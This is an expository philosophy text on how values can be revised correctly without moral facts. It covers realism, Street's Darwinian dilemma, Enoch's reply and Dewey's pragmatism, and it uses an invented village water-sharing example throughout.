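# Pragmatist and constructivist standards for revising values without moral facts

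## What it means to revise values correctly

People, communities and institutions see some changes to the values they live by as corrections, but not others. A country that extends the vote to women usually holds that it has put something right, whereas a family that moves its weekly dinner from Friday to Sunday has only done something different. Philosophers disagree about what makes a revision correct. Moral realists hold that a revision is correct when it brings people's values closer to the moral facts. Pragmatists and constructivists think a revision can be correct without any such facts, and they look for the standard in practical problems, in procedures, or in what agents already value.

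### The terms of the dispute

A value specification is an explicit statement of what a person, community or institution is to value and act on. Examples include a family's written house rules and a hospital charter that ranks patient safety above cost. Because the statement is explicit, people can compare the old wording with the new and ask which is better. But Philip Kitcher points out in *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012) that some of what matters in an ethical practice does not take the form of statements.

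A revision is a correction if it makes a value specification better by some standard, and a mere change if it only makes it different. A book club that moves its meetings from Tuesday to Thursday has normally made a mere change. If it drops a rule barring newcomers from choosing the book, it has made a correction, at least by the standard that every member should have a say. Most of the philosophical argument is about which standard to use, which this definition leaves open. Kitcher's example is an early form of the law of retaliation, under which a man who killed another man's child was punished by having his own child killed. Later versions punish the killer himself. Kitcher does not think they settle how wrongdoers should be punished, but he finds it hard to see the step as a mere change.

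As that example suggests, a correction need not produce a good code. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, treats moral progress as relative. Calling equal suffrage progress compares it with the unequal suffrage of the early twentieth century and leaves open how well things stand now. A correction also does not require a perfect code to aim at. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) contrasts a trial, which ends in a ruling, with reform of the legal system, which can go on indefinitely. Reformers need not suppose that a best possible system exists.

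A moral fact is a fact about what is right, good or owed that holds regardless of what anyone thinks or wants, or what any procedure yields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this independence with a diamond, which would be made of carbon even if everyone believed otherwise, but would be worth more than its $1000 price if everyone thought it was. If there are moral facts, the wrongness of breaking a promise to a friend is like the diamond's composition, not its price. Whether a remark was cruel still depends partly on what the speaker intended and how much it hurt. A believer in moral facts can accept this and still hold that, given the intention and the hurt, nobody's opinion settles whether the remark was wrong.

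On the correspondence account, a moral judgment is true when it matches a moral fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) compares the claim that Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. The claim about Nyx is true if Nyx is a black cat, and on this account the claim about Nigel is likewise true if he has that obligation.

Minimal truth is a much thinner notion, on which calling a judgment true only repeats it. When one friend says "You shouldn't have read her diary" and another answers "True", the second has agreed with the first without adding any theory about what the world contains. An opponent of moral facts can therefore say that it is true, or even a fact, that reading the diary was wrong. But once both sides may speak of truth and facts, the opponents need another way to state what they deny, as the Stanford Encyclopedia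 of Philosophy entry on realism points out. One candidate is independence from human minds, though the entry warns that this works badly as a general test of realism because it would rule out realism about psychology. Independence is still what matters in the dispute over revision, since pragmatists and constructivists can use the word "true" freely but do without a truth that holds whatever anyone wants and whatever any procedure yields.

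### Correct answers without moral facts

Even if there are no moral facts, moral questions may have correct answers, and some revisions of values may be corrections rather than mere changes. Denying this requires assuming that only a matching moral fact could make a moral answer correct, and other kinds of correctness give reason to doubt that assumption. A diamond's price depends on what people think it is worth, but an appraiser who quotes $100 for a $1000 diamond has made a mistake. Votes and counting rules determine who wins an election, and a whole town can be wrong about who won. A roof repair is good if it keeps the rain out. These cases all involve facts about buyers, ballots and rain, but none involves a further fact about correctness that would hold whatever people wanted and whatever rules they followed.

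Some opponents of moral facts accept the bleak conclusion. Error theorists think that people mean their moral judgments to be true but that none of them are, much as an atheist thinks about religious claims. Non-cognitivists such as A. J. Ayer think that a person who calls stealing wrong expresses disapproval and makes no claim that could be true or false. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism lists another option, non-objectivism, which holds that there are moral truths and that they depend on us. Someone who takes this view can accept moral knowledge, just as a jeweller can know what a stone is worth even though its worth depends on us.

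Constructivism is usually a view of this type. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists have to reject the correspondence theory of truth, but they can still hold that judgments about what to do are true or false. The constructivist Christine Korsgaard says that constructivists and realists disagree about the order of explanation. Realists think that some procedures for answering moral questions are correct because they track existing answers, whereas Korsgaard thinks that there are answers because there are correct procedures for arriving at them.

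The comparison with prices, elections and roofs shows only that the absence of moral facts does not by itself rule out revising values correctly. Those who deny moral facts must still supply a standard for correct revision. This may be difficult, because a price binds only people who want to trade and an election only those who live under its rules, while people expect morality to bind more widely.

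### Four revisions of a village code

In an invented case, a village of twelve households shares 120 units of water during a drought. Each household needs 8 units, so the village has 24 more than it needs. But under the village code, six senior households get 15 units each and six junior households get 5 each, which leaves every senior household with 7 units more than it needs and every junior household 3 short. The junior households complain, and the village considers four ways of revising the code.

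| | Each senior household | Each junior household | Total water | Junior share against a need of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present code | 15 | 5 | 120 | 3 short |
| Revision A | 10 | 10 | 120 | 2 over |
| Revision B | 12 | 8 | 120 | exactly met |
| Revision C | 15 | 5 | 120 | 3 short |
| Revision D | 15 | 9 | 144 | 1 over |

Revision A gives every household the same share. Revision B keeps an advantage for the seniors but raises the juniors' shares to what they need. Under Revision C, the shares stay the same and the junior households are taught that 5 units is their due. Revision D takes 24 units from a hamlet downstream, which has no say, so that the seniors lose nothing and the juniors get 9.

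Revisions A, B and D all end the shortage in the village. Under revision C, the junior households stop complaining but remain 3 units short. If the village had described its problem as discontent, C would count as a solution and would require little of the seniors. If it had described the problem as thirst among the twelve households, D would solve it as well as A. We can calculate how much water each household gets and whether that covers its need, but not whether thirst or discontent is the problem to solve, whether the hamlet's loss matters, or whether seniority earns a larger share. The question is what could make one of these revisions correct.

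### What a standard of revision has to do

An adequate standard for revising values should distinguish correction from mere change, allow for the possibility that the reviser is wrong, give the reviser a reason to comply, and provide a way to choose between rival revisions.

A standard can fail to tell correction from mere change in two ways, by recognising no corrections or by recognising too many. If there are no corrections, according to Kitcher, one would have to treat the reintroduction of slavery in the New World and its later abolition symmetrically, as mere changes. A standard that approves whatever the village decides recognises too many, since it would count a move from 15 and 5 to 10 and 10 as a correction, and the move back as another. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* proposes a minimal check on both failures. Clear cases such as the abolition of slavery help to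 fix what "moral progress" means, so an account on which abolition was not progress is no longer about moral progress. This is a fair test of a theory, but it will not persuade a sceptic, who doubts that the clear cases are progress.

The reviser must also be able to get things wrong. People sometimes conclude that their own past disapproval was sincere but misguided, and they could not be right about this if sincerity guaranteed correctness. One senior household may misjudge what is fair, or a whole village may agree on a code and be mistaken together. An appraiser can be wrong about the price of a diamond, but there is hardly any room for everyone to be wrong about it. An election leaves more room for shared error because a whole town can miscount, though nobody can appeal from the counting rules to some truer winner. Moral facts allow for error on any scale, which is a large part of their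 attraction but also makes them harder to know. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism observes, facts that do not depend on our thinking are precisely those about which we can all be mistaken, so it is hard to want both such facts and a guarantee of knowing them.

If some standard picks out Revision A, each senior household has to give up 5 units and may ask why it should. Many standards give no reasons to people outside the activity they govern. Someone who does not play chess, for example, has no reason to care that a move is poor chess. Korsgaard raises this difficulty against realists. Even if it is a fact that deception is wrong, she asks how awareness of that fact could rationally compel anyone to refrain from deceiving. Pragmatists face a version of the same question. Kitcher holds that ethics has a function, and a review of his book *The Ethical Project*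 in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that readers will still ask whether fulfilling that function is good. Replying that people feel bound would not be enough. Kitcher himself distinguishes the authority people feel, which upbringing can produce, from the real authority his critics want him to explain, and Revision C would produce plenty of felt authority. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* asks for more than a reason. It holds that people do something wrong if they could make some moral progress without any morally significant drawback and do not, and that a theory of progress has to capture this.

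Choosing between two possible revisions is harder than finding fault with the present code. Revisions A and B both leave every household in the village with enough, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone could say which is better without a moral assumption about equality or social rank. Kitcher compares the problem with transport, where a faster journey and a safer one are both improvements, but travellers sometimes have to trade one for the other. He calls the ethical counterpart functional conflict, in which a revision serves one function of ethics at the expense of another. O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues argue in *Deus Ex Machina*, their critique of Kitcher, that this conflict also unsettles the line between correction and mere change. If progress means fulfilling the functions of ethics better, and a revision fulfils one better and another worse, we cannot tell from the definition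 whether the revision was progress. Perhaps some choices have no single right answer. If a standard cannot rank two revisions, it should still make clear why they are equal or why nobody can compare them.

Success at one of these tasks can make another harder. If correctness depended on what the senior households already wanted, they would have an obvious reason to comply, but there would be little they could be wrong about. A standard independent of what anyone wanted would put no limit on how wrong they could be, but their reason to comply with it would need explaining.

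### The main positions

Moral realists hold that a revision of the village code is correct when it brings the code closer to the moral facts, such as what each household is due.

Pragmatists such as John Dewey and Philip Kitcher judge a revision by how well it solves a practical problem. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* presents Kitcher's view that societies progress when they overcome their problems by amending their moral practices.

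Proceduralists look at how people reached the revision. In *Progress and Regression*, which Fuerstein discusses in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, Rahel Jaeggi counts a change as progress if it comes about through learning and problem-solving, whether or not it arrives at some good people could have specified beforehand.

Constructivists hold that truths about what people have reason to do follow from the standpoint of agents who must decide how to act, or from a procedure that such agents would accept. Korsgaard, who builds on Kant, treats correct principles as solutions to practical problems and derives their authority from what it takes to be a rational agent at all. Sharon Street, who builds on Hume, holds that what is correct for an agent depends on what that agent already values, so agents with different values might have different correct answers about what to do.

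These positions overlap. Kitcher's later work appeals to an ideal conversation among everyone a revision might affect, so *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* treats him as a proceduralist.

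## Moral facts as the standard of correctness

Moral realists judge a revision of values by how closely the revised values match the moral facts. A revision can therefore be a correction or a mistake regardless of what the community thinks of it.

Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, divides moral realism into three claims: sincere moral judgments express beliefs, some of these beliefs are true, and their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes, including those people would have under ideal conditions. The third claim separates realists from constructivists, although both accept that a person can be wrong about what she ought to do. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, describes a constructivist for whom a person's reasons depend on the judgments she would hold after putting all her values in order.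 This constructivist can say that her present judgment is mistaken, but only a realist can add that she might still be mistaken after putting her values in order. Horn, in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism*, requires only the fundamental moral standards to be independent of attitudes, so a realist can accept that a past promise of 15 units might affect what the senior households are due.

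If every household, junior and senior, came to believe under Revision C that juniors were due 5 units, a realist could still say they were all wrong. Realism also explains how communities can disagree about morality. If "fair" only meant "approved of here", two villages could each call their own code fair without contradicting each other, even if one had adopted equal shares and the other had kept a premium for seniority. For a realist, both villages are talking about the same thing, and at most one of them is right.

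Realists therefore need moral words to keep the same reference when communities use them differently. *Realism, Metasemantics, and Risk* argues that any plausible realist view has to explain how "ought" does this. Timothy Williamson offers another way to preserve the disagreement in *Good as Usual* (2025). Clarke-Doane (2026) reports in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that two groups whose words draw different distinctions may still disagree over which distinction is more natural, meaning which better follows real divisions in the world. This would give the two villages something to argue about, but a village that lost the argument could still ask why the more natural distinction should decide who gets the water.

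Critics often cite the extent of moral disagreement as evidence against moral facts. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, separates several such arguments and concludes that some plainly fail, while others pose a challenge but there is no reason to think realists cannot meet it. Disagreement alone is compatible with one side being wrong. Realists do need to explain why errors last, and in the village that explanation could start with the seniors' 7 spare units.

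### Two kinds of moral fact

David Enoch and Russ Shafer-Landau are non-naturalists, which means they hold that moral facts are not a kind of natural fact, such as a fact about health or happiness. On Street's description of the view, moral facts also have no causal effects. Enoch openly accepts that the view adds to what exists. *The despair of normative realism bot* quotes his remark that his Robust Realism "wears its ontological commitment on its sleeve".

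Facts without effects cannot be observed, so non-naturalists think we learn them by reflection. In his 2003 book *Moral Realism*, Shafer-Landau argued that some moral principles are self-evident, meaning that someone who properly understands and thinks about them can have good reason to believe them without inferring them from anything else. Enoch's best-known argument is about whether such truths exist. As the philosopher Alex Worsnip explains it, Enoch starts from the idea that we may believe in entities our best explanations cannot do without. He then argues that people deciding what to do cannot do without normative truths, and may believe in them for the same reason. If the argument works, the villagers have reason to think there is a truth about how to share the water, but the argument does not help them find out what it is.

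Naturalists such as Richard Boyd, Peter Railton and Nicholas Sturgeon hold that moral facts are natural facts, or consist of them, roughly as water is H₂O. Natural facts have effects, so there can be evidence of moral facts. In Sturgeon's example, Hitler's depravity helps explain his actions, so his actions are evidence of his depravity. Boyd compares moral inquiry with science, where researchers begin with theories that are roughly right, use them to interpret what they observe, and improve the theories as they go. He takes goodness to be a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to support one another. On this view, the village can learn something about its code by watching what happens to the households that live under it.

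According to Street, the naturalists Sturgeon and David Brink both hold that we find out which natural facts are the moral ones by doing moral theory alongside our best account of everything else, rather than by observation alone.

Railton's view is harder to classify as realist or antirealist. He identifies a person's own good, roughly, with what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. Street imagines Ann, whose good on this account includes a long life. If Ann's attitudes changed so much that even with full information she would no longer want to want a long life, it would stop being part of her good. Street therefore counts this part of Railton's theory as antirealist, though Railton calls himself a realist. Tying a person's good to what she would want makes it easier to see how we could learn about it, but gives up some of the independence from people's attitudes that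 lets a realist say everyone might be wrong.

### Reflective equilibrium

Naturalists and many non-naturalists revise moral views by the same method, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Street describes a widespread consensus that this method, broadly understood, is the only one ethics has.

A person starts with her considered judgments, those she makes calmly, with the relevant information and little to gain from the answer. She gives more weight to those that seem right if anything is. Next she looks for principles that would account for these judgments and checks what the principles imply about other cases. Sooner or later a principle conflicts with a judgment, or both depend on a factual belief that turns out to be false. She then gives up whichever has less support, which may be the principle if the judgment against it is very firm, or the judgment if the principle explains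 much else. She keeps adjusting until her judgments, principles and factual beliefs fit together, and starts again when a new case or fact upsets the fit.

A constructivist could follow the same steps and hold that whatever survives them is correct because it survived. A realist treats the considered judgments as fallible evidence, like readings from instruments, some of which may be faulty. If most of the readings are roughly accurate, checking how well they fit together is a good way to find the inaccurate ones. The realist therefore takes the fit among judgments as evidence that they are true, but not as what makes them true.

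The villagers' judgment that seniority earns a larger share conflicts with their judgment that nobody should go thirsty while a neighbour has water to spare. If they are surer of the second, they could apply seniority only to the water left over once every household has its 8 units (Revision B), or drop it altogether (Revision A). A realist would say that both revisions are probably closer to the moral facts than the present code, but that whichever one the villagers choose, the other could be better.

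A consistent set of false judgments would also reach equilibrium. A village that was certain that rank matters morally, and had built its other views around that belief, might find little to correct. The method leads towards the moral facts only if the judgments people start with are reliable enough, and Street argues that realists have no good reason to think they are.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

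The first premise of Street's argument is that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Creatures that took their offspring's hunger as a reason to feed them would leave more descendants than creatures that took danger as a reason to run towards it. Across cultures, people tend to judge that their own survival matters, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should repay help with help. These are the judgments one would expect if selection had shaped what people value. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help others who have groomed or shared food with them.

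Street thinks that our ancestors inherited simple tendencies to feel that something called for a response, rather than finished moral judgments, and that we would have reached very different judgments on reflection if these tendencies had been very different. If humans had evolved as lions did, men might feel that killing another man's infants was called for, and women might not hold it against them. Street accepts that culture and reasoning have also shaped our values, and she makes her whole argument conditional on the evolutionary story being roughly right. Shafer-Landau finds the story plausible but notes that it involves a good deal of speculation, since it infers prehistoric causes from the beliefs people hold today.

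The second premise is that realists must either deny that this influence is related to the moral facts or claim that it is.

Suppose moral realists hold that natural selection pushed our values in directions unrelated to the moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. Our values could also match the truth by luck, but the range of possible values is so large that the luck would have to be extraordinary. On this view, we should conclude that most of our moral judgments are probably false.

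This reasoning does not require anyone to know what the moral facts are. Shafer-Landau illustrates the general pattern with a man who states exactly how many fish are in the world's oceans because he assumes the number equals the American trade deficit. Nobody has to count the fish to see that he has given no reason to believe his figure.

A realist might answer that reasoning corrects for the influence of natural selection on our values. Street replies that we can only assess some of our values by relying on others. If selection distorted all of them, it also distorted the judgments we use to check them, and she compares the process to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. This directly challenges the realist reading of reflective equilibrium, because it casts doubt on all the judgments we would use to revise our values.

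The realist could look for a judgment that selection did not shape. Shafer-Landau considers Michael Huemer's suggestion that formal principles qualify, such as that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. He finds that these principles have too little content to support any particular moral conclusion, and they would not settle how the village should divide 120 units of water. Compassion for vulnerable strangers and concern for future generations have more content and do not seem to be ways of leaving more descendants. But Shafer-Landau concedes that even these could be indirect products of selection.

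If the realist instead claims a relation, the natural one is tracking, on which our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths, just as cheetahs survived because they were fast. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Her explanation, which makes no reference to moral facts, is that certain judgments helped our ancestors by leading them to act in useful ways, whether or not the judgments were true. For example, a parent who thinks she ought to feed her child does so, and the child survives.

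Street also finds the tracking hypothesis obscure. An animal benefits from noticing a predator, but most animals gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency radio waves, and it is hard to see what our ancestors gained from detecting facts that could neither feed nor hurt them. Her own hypothesis also explains cases that tracking does not. For example, people have a strong tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. This tendency may well have helped our ancestors reproduce, but a realist who thinks it mistaken cannot explain it as the detection of a moral truth.

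Naturalists have a better answer to the charge of obscurity than non-naturalists do. If moral facts are facts about things like need and injury, selection could have equipped us to notice them, just as it equipped us to notice predators. Street replies that we can notice injuries without knowing that moral facts consist of them. Naturalists rely on their existing moral judgments to identify which natural facts are the moral ones, and the question about selection applies to those judgments too. She seems to be right about this. The naturalist has explained how we could track need, but a senior household can agree that the juniors are 3 units short and still deny that this matters as much as rank.

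Some realists defend tracking anyway. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail, so realists can resist the dilemma. Others suggest that moral knowledge is a by-product of some more general ability, as knowledge of astrophysics is. Street answers that an ability to detect independent moral truths would have to be highly specialised, and so is no more likely than the human eye to have arisen by accident.

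### Third-factor replies

Street believes that a realist who denies that natural selection tracked the moral facts must hold that selection and those facts are unrelated. But beliefs can match facts without having been selected for matching them. When air pressure drops, a barometer's needle moves and a storm often follows. Neither causes the other, but the drop in pressure explains why they go together.

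Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks the strongest version of the challenge to realists is to explain why our normative beliefs correlate with independent normative truths. If the truths have no effects, they cannot cause the beliefs, and if they are independent of the beliefs, the beliefs cannot make them true. Enoch looks for a third factor that connects the two, and he finds it in what selection favours, which is roughly survival.

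He first assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Second, he holds that selection favours creatures whose values lead them to do what helps them survive, so creatures like us come to value such things. Third, if survival is good, then what promotes it is usually good to some extent. It follows that many of the values selection gave us are roughly correct, even though their correctness played no part in producing them. Reflection can then start from these values and correct the rest. It would have a lot to correct, since taking the hamlet's water under Revision D might also help the village survive.

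Critics object that the first step assumes what is in dispute. The claim that survival is good is itself a moral judgment, and selection would have led us to make it whether or not it was true. Street imagines people who had evolved more like social insects, devoted to the community and almost indifferent to their own survival. Such people could follow Enoch's reasoning but start by assuming that only the community's welfare is good. They would observe that selection had led them to value it and conclude that their values were roughly correct. Where their values contradicted ours, at least one group would be wrong, even though both had reasoned the same way.

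A defender of Enoch can reply that nobody can show any basic way of forming beliefs to be reliable without relying on something. For example, we use physics and biology to explain why our eyes are trustworthy, but we learned both partly by looking. *Darwin and moral realism* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It argues that, for a particular normative claim, realists can accept one side of the dilemma if the claim is true and the other side if it is false, so the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, make a related point against Philip Kitcher, who also argues that realists cannot explain how people come to know moral truths. They say that if we had to give up every judgment whose reliability our best explanations do not support, we would also have to give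 up many philosophical judgments, possibly including Kitcher's own.

These replies show that the dilemma does not refute realism. A realist who is already confident that survival is good can explain how people came to believe it and need not treat the match between belief and fact as a coincidence. But the comparison with eyesight is limited, because we can check what we see by touch, measurement and predictions that may fail, and any of these could show that we had seen wrongly. Shafer-Landau, setting out the case against realism, includes the premise that we can confirm the reliability of our moral faculties only by relying on moral beliefs. He accepts this premise for most of his discussion, and Enoch's explanation does not remove the difficulty, because it starts from a moral belief.

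### Detecting moral error

If moral facts are independent of what people think, as realists hold, people can be wrong about morality on any scale, but their errors are also harder to find. *Realism, Metasemantics, and Risk* argues that if realists can keep the reference of "ought" fixed while people's use of it varies, normative beliefs will be at risk of being false and so will not be knowledge. A community could change how it used the word and not notice that its claims had become false.

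Realists can offer some methods of detection. Reflective equilibrium exposes inconsistencies and moral views that rest on factual mistakes. Braddock and Rosenberg add that impartial empathy and reasoning about people's interests might be reliable ways of reaching moral truths, so realists need not believe in flashes of moral insight. In the village, this would mean finding out what it is like to live on 5 units when you need 8, and comparing that with what a senior household would lose by giving up water it does not need. Braddock and Rosenberg doubt that such explanations succeed, though they think the case against these explanations is incomplete. Empathy and reasoning about interests are reliable methods only if moral truths depend fairly impartially on human interests, and a senior household that believes in rank will deny that they do.

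So a realist who wants to revise a code still needs a way to tell when it is wrong. If every household accepted Revision C and had made its other beliefs consistent with it, the realist could say the village was mistaken, but the villagers might have no way to find out. This problem is separate from Korsgaard's complaint that knowing a moral fact would not tell us how to act, and from the historical question of whether past reformers discovered anything.

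## Dewey and Kitcher on judging values by the problems they solve

Pragmatists base their standard of correctness on problems people can observe. Villagers can tell whether six households are short of water, for example, even if they cannot tell whether their code matches the moral facts. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) held that people should test a value by living by it and seeing whether it solves the problem they had. Philip Kitcher, who draws on Dewey, adds a history of the purposes ethics has served and uses it to define moral progress and moral truth.

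During Dewey's lifetime, the United States changed from a country of farms and small towns into an industrial one with mass immigration and bitter conflicts between employers and workers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey thought traditional morality could not cope with these changes and philosophers who searched for one supreme principle were little help. He looked instead for a method people could use to improve their value judgments as circumstances changed.

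### From a blocked habit to a new valuation

On Dewey's account, most of what people do is habit, and they learn their most important habits from the people around them. A small child will eat almost anything but grows up to enjoy some foods and feel disgust at others. Her society may have started avoiding a certain food because a disaster once happened after people ate it, and may keep avoiding it long after people have forgotten the disaster.

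People start to deliberate when a habit stops working. They may lack the means to continue it, their circumstances may change so that it has bad results, or they may have to live with others whose habits conflict with theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who eats ice cream out of habit and keeps getting stomach aches.

At first she knows only that something is wrong. Then she notices that the aches follow the ice cream and works out that she cannot digest lactose, a sugar in milk. This gives her a definite problem, and she thinks of three solutions: giving up ice cream, taking pills that prevent the symptoms, or switching to lactose-free ice cream. Before choosing, she imagines what each would be like. The pills might have side effects, and the lactose-free kind might not taste good. She concludes that the pills would be a nuisance and that lactose-free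 ice cream tastes as good as regular ice cream, so she decides to switch to it.

Her decision is provisional. She has to eat the new ice cream for a while and see whether the aches stop and whether she still enjoys it. If both happen, she keeps her new preference. If the aches continue, she may have to change her view of the problem as well as her solution, as a doctor may reconsider a diagnosis when the treatment fails.

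If the new preference works, she goes from wanting ice cream without thinking about it to wanting a particular kind and knowing why. For Dewey, a solution has to let people act again without the trouble that stopped them, and it may do so by changing what they want.

### Valuing and evaluating

Dewey would say that the woman valued ice cream from the start but evaluated it only when she began to deliberate. Valuing, which he also called prizing, means liking or disliking something in a way that involves a tendency to act. It requires no thought. An infant who turns towards a human voice values it, and so does a child who jumps up and down and shouts "goody!" at an ice cream. If the child says "I like ice cream", she reports that she values it, but she has not made a value judgment. She makes one when she evaluates, or appraises, the ice cream by asking whether she ought to value it.

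Welchman (2010), in *Dewey's moral philosophy*, explains that Dewey blamed other philosophers for confusing likings with judgments of value. If our likings were already judgments of value, we could not really disagree about values, criticise them with reasons, or sincerely wonder what we valued. Dewey thought people obviously do all three.

For Dewey, a value judgment predicts both that acting in a certain way will have certain consequences and that we will value those consequences when they occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums this up as "try it, you'll like it". The woman's judgment in favour of lactose-free ice cream would be wrong if her aches continued, or if they stopped but she came to dislike the taste. She can test the first prediction like any other claim about cause and effect, and the second by noticing how she responds. Eames (1961) reports in *The Cognitive and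 the Noncognitive in Dewey’s Theory of Valuation* that Dewey regarded his theory of valuation as a special case of his general method of inquiry.

The test lets Dewey distinguish correction from mere change. The woman has corrected her preference, because acting on the old one made her ill and acting on the new one does not, whereas someone who switches from vanilla to chocolate on a whim has only changed theirs. She can also be mistaken about what is good for her, even though Dewey was not a realist. On Welchman's reading, he held that value judgments are true or false in a pragmatic sense, but did not believe in special moral facts for them to match.

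Even a well-tested judgment may fail later, because circumstances change and nobody knows the results of untried options. Dewey therefore objected to moral teaching that demands unquestioning obedience, which gives people no chance to learn whether they could live better.

Dewey recognised three sources of evidence on moral questions: what a person desires after reflection, what other people demand of her, and what observers approve or disapprove of. He thought that none of these reduces to the others or automatically overrides them. A community that tries a new rule should therefore watch for new regrets, complaints and disapproval, and count them as evidence against the rule.

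The community should not take all this evidence at face value, since some complaints are unreasonable and some regrets show only that an old habit is hard to give up. But whoever decides which complaints are unreasonable has a lot of influence over the result, and in the village that might be a senior household. Dewey warned that people in authority easily come to believe that whatever they want is right, and that even the well-meaning among them are likely to lose touch with what others need.

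### Revising ends as well as means

A common objection is that Dewey's method tests only the means to an end. The woman wanted to enjoy her dessert without pain, and her inquiry showed her how. If that is all inquiry can do, Dewey must either assume an ultimate end that inquiry cannot test or accept whatever ends people happen to have.

Dewey replied that people do not fully know what their end is until they know what achieving it involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She considers jumping it, then laying a log across. The only log long enough is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a fall could injure her seriously. A hungry-looking bear is also on the other side. What she learns gives her good reason to stop wanting to reach the lake. It would have been irrational for her to treat the lake as a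 fixed end before she had looked into what reaching it involved.

Since ends have consequences of their own, people can compare them much as they compare means. Welchman describes a sailor who sees a storm ahead and has to choose a port. One port is very safe but would delay the voyage and cost him money. Another is less safe but would delay him less. His home port would also cost him money, but the crew could see their families. Whichever port he chooses becomes his end for the time being, but it is also a means of continuing the voyage, and the voyage is a means to something else.

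The sailor can also ask what his ranking of the ports reveals about his character, and whether he likes what it reveals. On Welchman's reading, Dewey distinguishes moral judgments from other practical ones by this concern with character. A person making a moral judgment considers how acting on it would affect her own dispositions, as well as its other effects.

This helps Dewey with attitudes that seem bad whatever their results. Laughing at earthquake victims may not add to their suffering, but Dewey could still condemn it because taking pleasure in suffering tends to lead to cruelty, and each indulgence strengthens the tendency. People who think the attitude is bad in itself will feel that this misplaces the fault. Dewey can agree that a sympathetic person hates the attitude at once, without working out its effects, and that she is right to. But he would still justify her hatred by what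 such attitudes typically lead to.

An opponent could also point out that the walker gave up the lake only because she already cared about avoiding injury. Dewey conceded that every deliberation relies on something the person holds dear and does not question at the time. But she can question it on another occasion, and can change how much weight she gives it. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who normally buys cheap, durable suits needs one for interviews for a much better-paid job. He has reason to give style more weight than usual, and may come to care about it more.

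If every end is also a means to something further, deliberation has no obvious stopping point. Dewey thought that people can stop once they have found a way to remove the problem they are deliberating about. Welchman adds that this need not make them short-sighted, because a person's present situation includes long-term projects such as bringing up a child. On this view, though, inquiry begins with what somebody finds troubling, and a senior household with 15 units of water may find nothing troubling until the juniors complain.

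### White's objection

In 1949, the philosopher Morton White argued that Dewey had failed to explain obligation. If someone investigates the consequences of a course of action, tries it, and still desires it, then it is a fact that she desires it after inquiry. White denied that such a fact could make the course of action desirable, in the sense that she ought to desire it. A hypothetical burglar, for example, might study the likely consequences of a burglary, carry it out, and be as pleased with the results as he expected. His judgment seems to have passed the same test as the woman's judgment about ice cream.

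White compared Dewey with another pragmatist, C. I. Lewis. According to Sánchez García's *A review of Morton White’s criticisms concerning Clarence Irving Lewis’ theory* (2017), Lewis agreed with Dewey that we learn from experience what is valuable, but held that empirical facts alone can never determine what is right and just. White thought Lewis improved on Dewey by drawing this distinction, but he did not think Lewis had explained obligation either.

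Sinclair (2014), in *Dewey and White on Value, Obligation, and Practical Judgment*, reads White as arguing that Dewey could not define moral judgments in empirical terms and still preserve their status as obligations. Readers have often attributed a different objection to White, that Dewey derived an "ought" from an "is".

A defender of Dewey can first point out that he never equated the desirable with whatever people desire. *The Desired and the Desirable in Dewey's Ethics* (1963) attributes to him the view that a thing must be desired to be desirable, but that this is not enough. This does not answer White, who was asking about desires that have already been through inquiry. A better answer is that Dewey took even these desires only as evidence of what is good, and that further inquiry could always overturn this evidence. White criticised Dewey for a definition he had not given, since Dewey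 was describing a method for finding out what is good.

Sinclair defends Dewey in a similar way. He argues that Dewey's practical judgments are fallible directives for dealing with problems that disrupt people's activities, and that White was wrong to treat them as a theory of moral obligation. He also argues that White relied on a sharp separation between describing and prescribing, which Dewey rejects in his account of inquiry. An instruction to mend a roof with slate, for example, depends on facts about slate and rain, but it also tells the owner what to do.

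This reply works well for the woman with the stomach ache. She wants the aches to stop, so she has a reason to follow a directive that will stop them. It works less well for the burglar, whose victims have a problem that he does not share. Dewey can appeal to the victims' claims, since he thought what is right does not reduce to what any individual finds good. But on Welchman's reading of Dewey, such claims get their authority from shared practices, and a person can refuse to take part in them. White's question about obligation therefore still applies to people who refuse. White continued the dispute in 1996 with *Desire and Desirability*, a rejoinder to a posthumous reply by Dewey.

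### Ethics as a social technology

Dewey left it to the people in each situation to say what their problem was. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher proposes that ethics began as a response to one problem, the limited altruism of our ancestors. He thinks they responded to one another's wishes enough to live together in small groups, but failed to respond so often that they had to spend a great deal of time making peace. He calls these lapses altruism failures.

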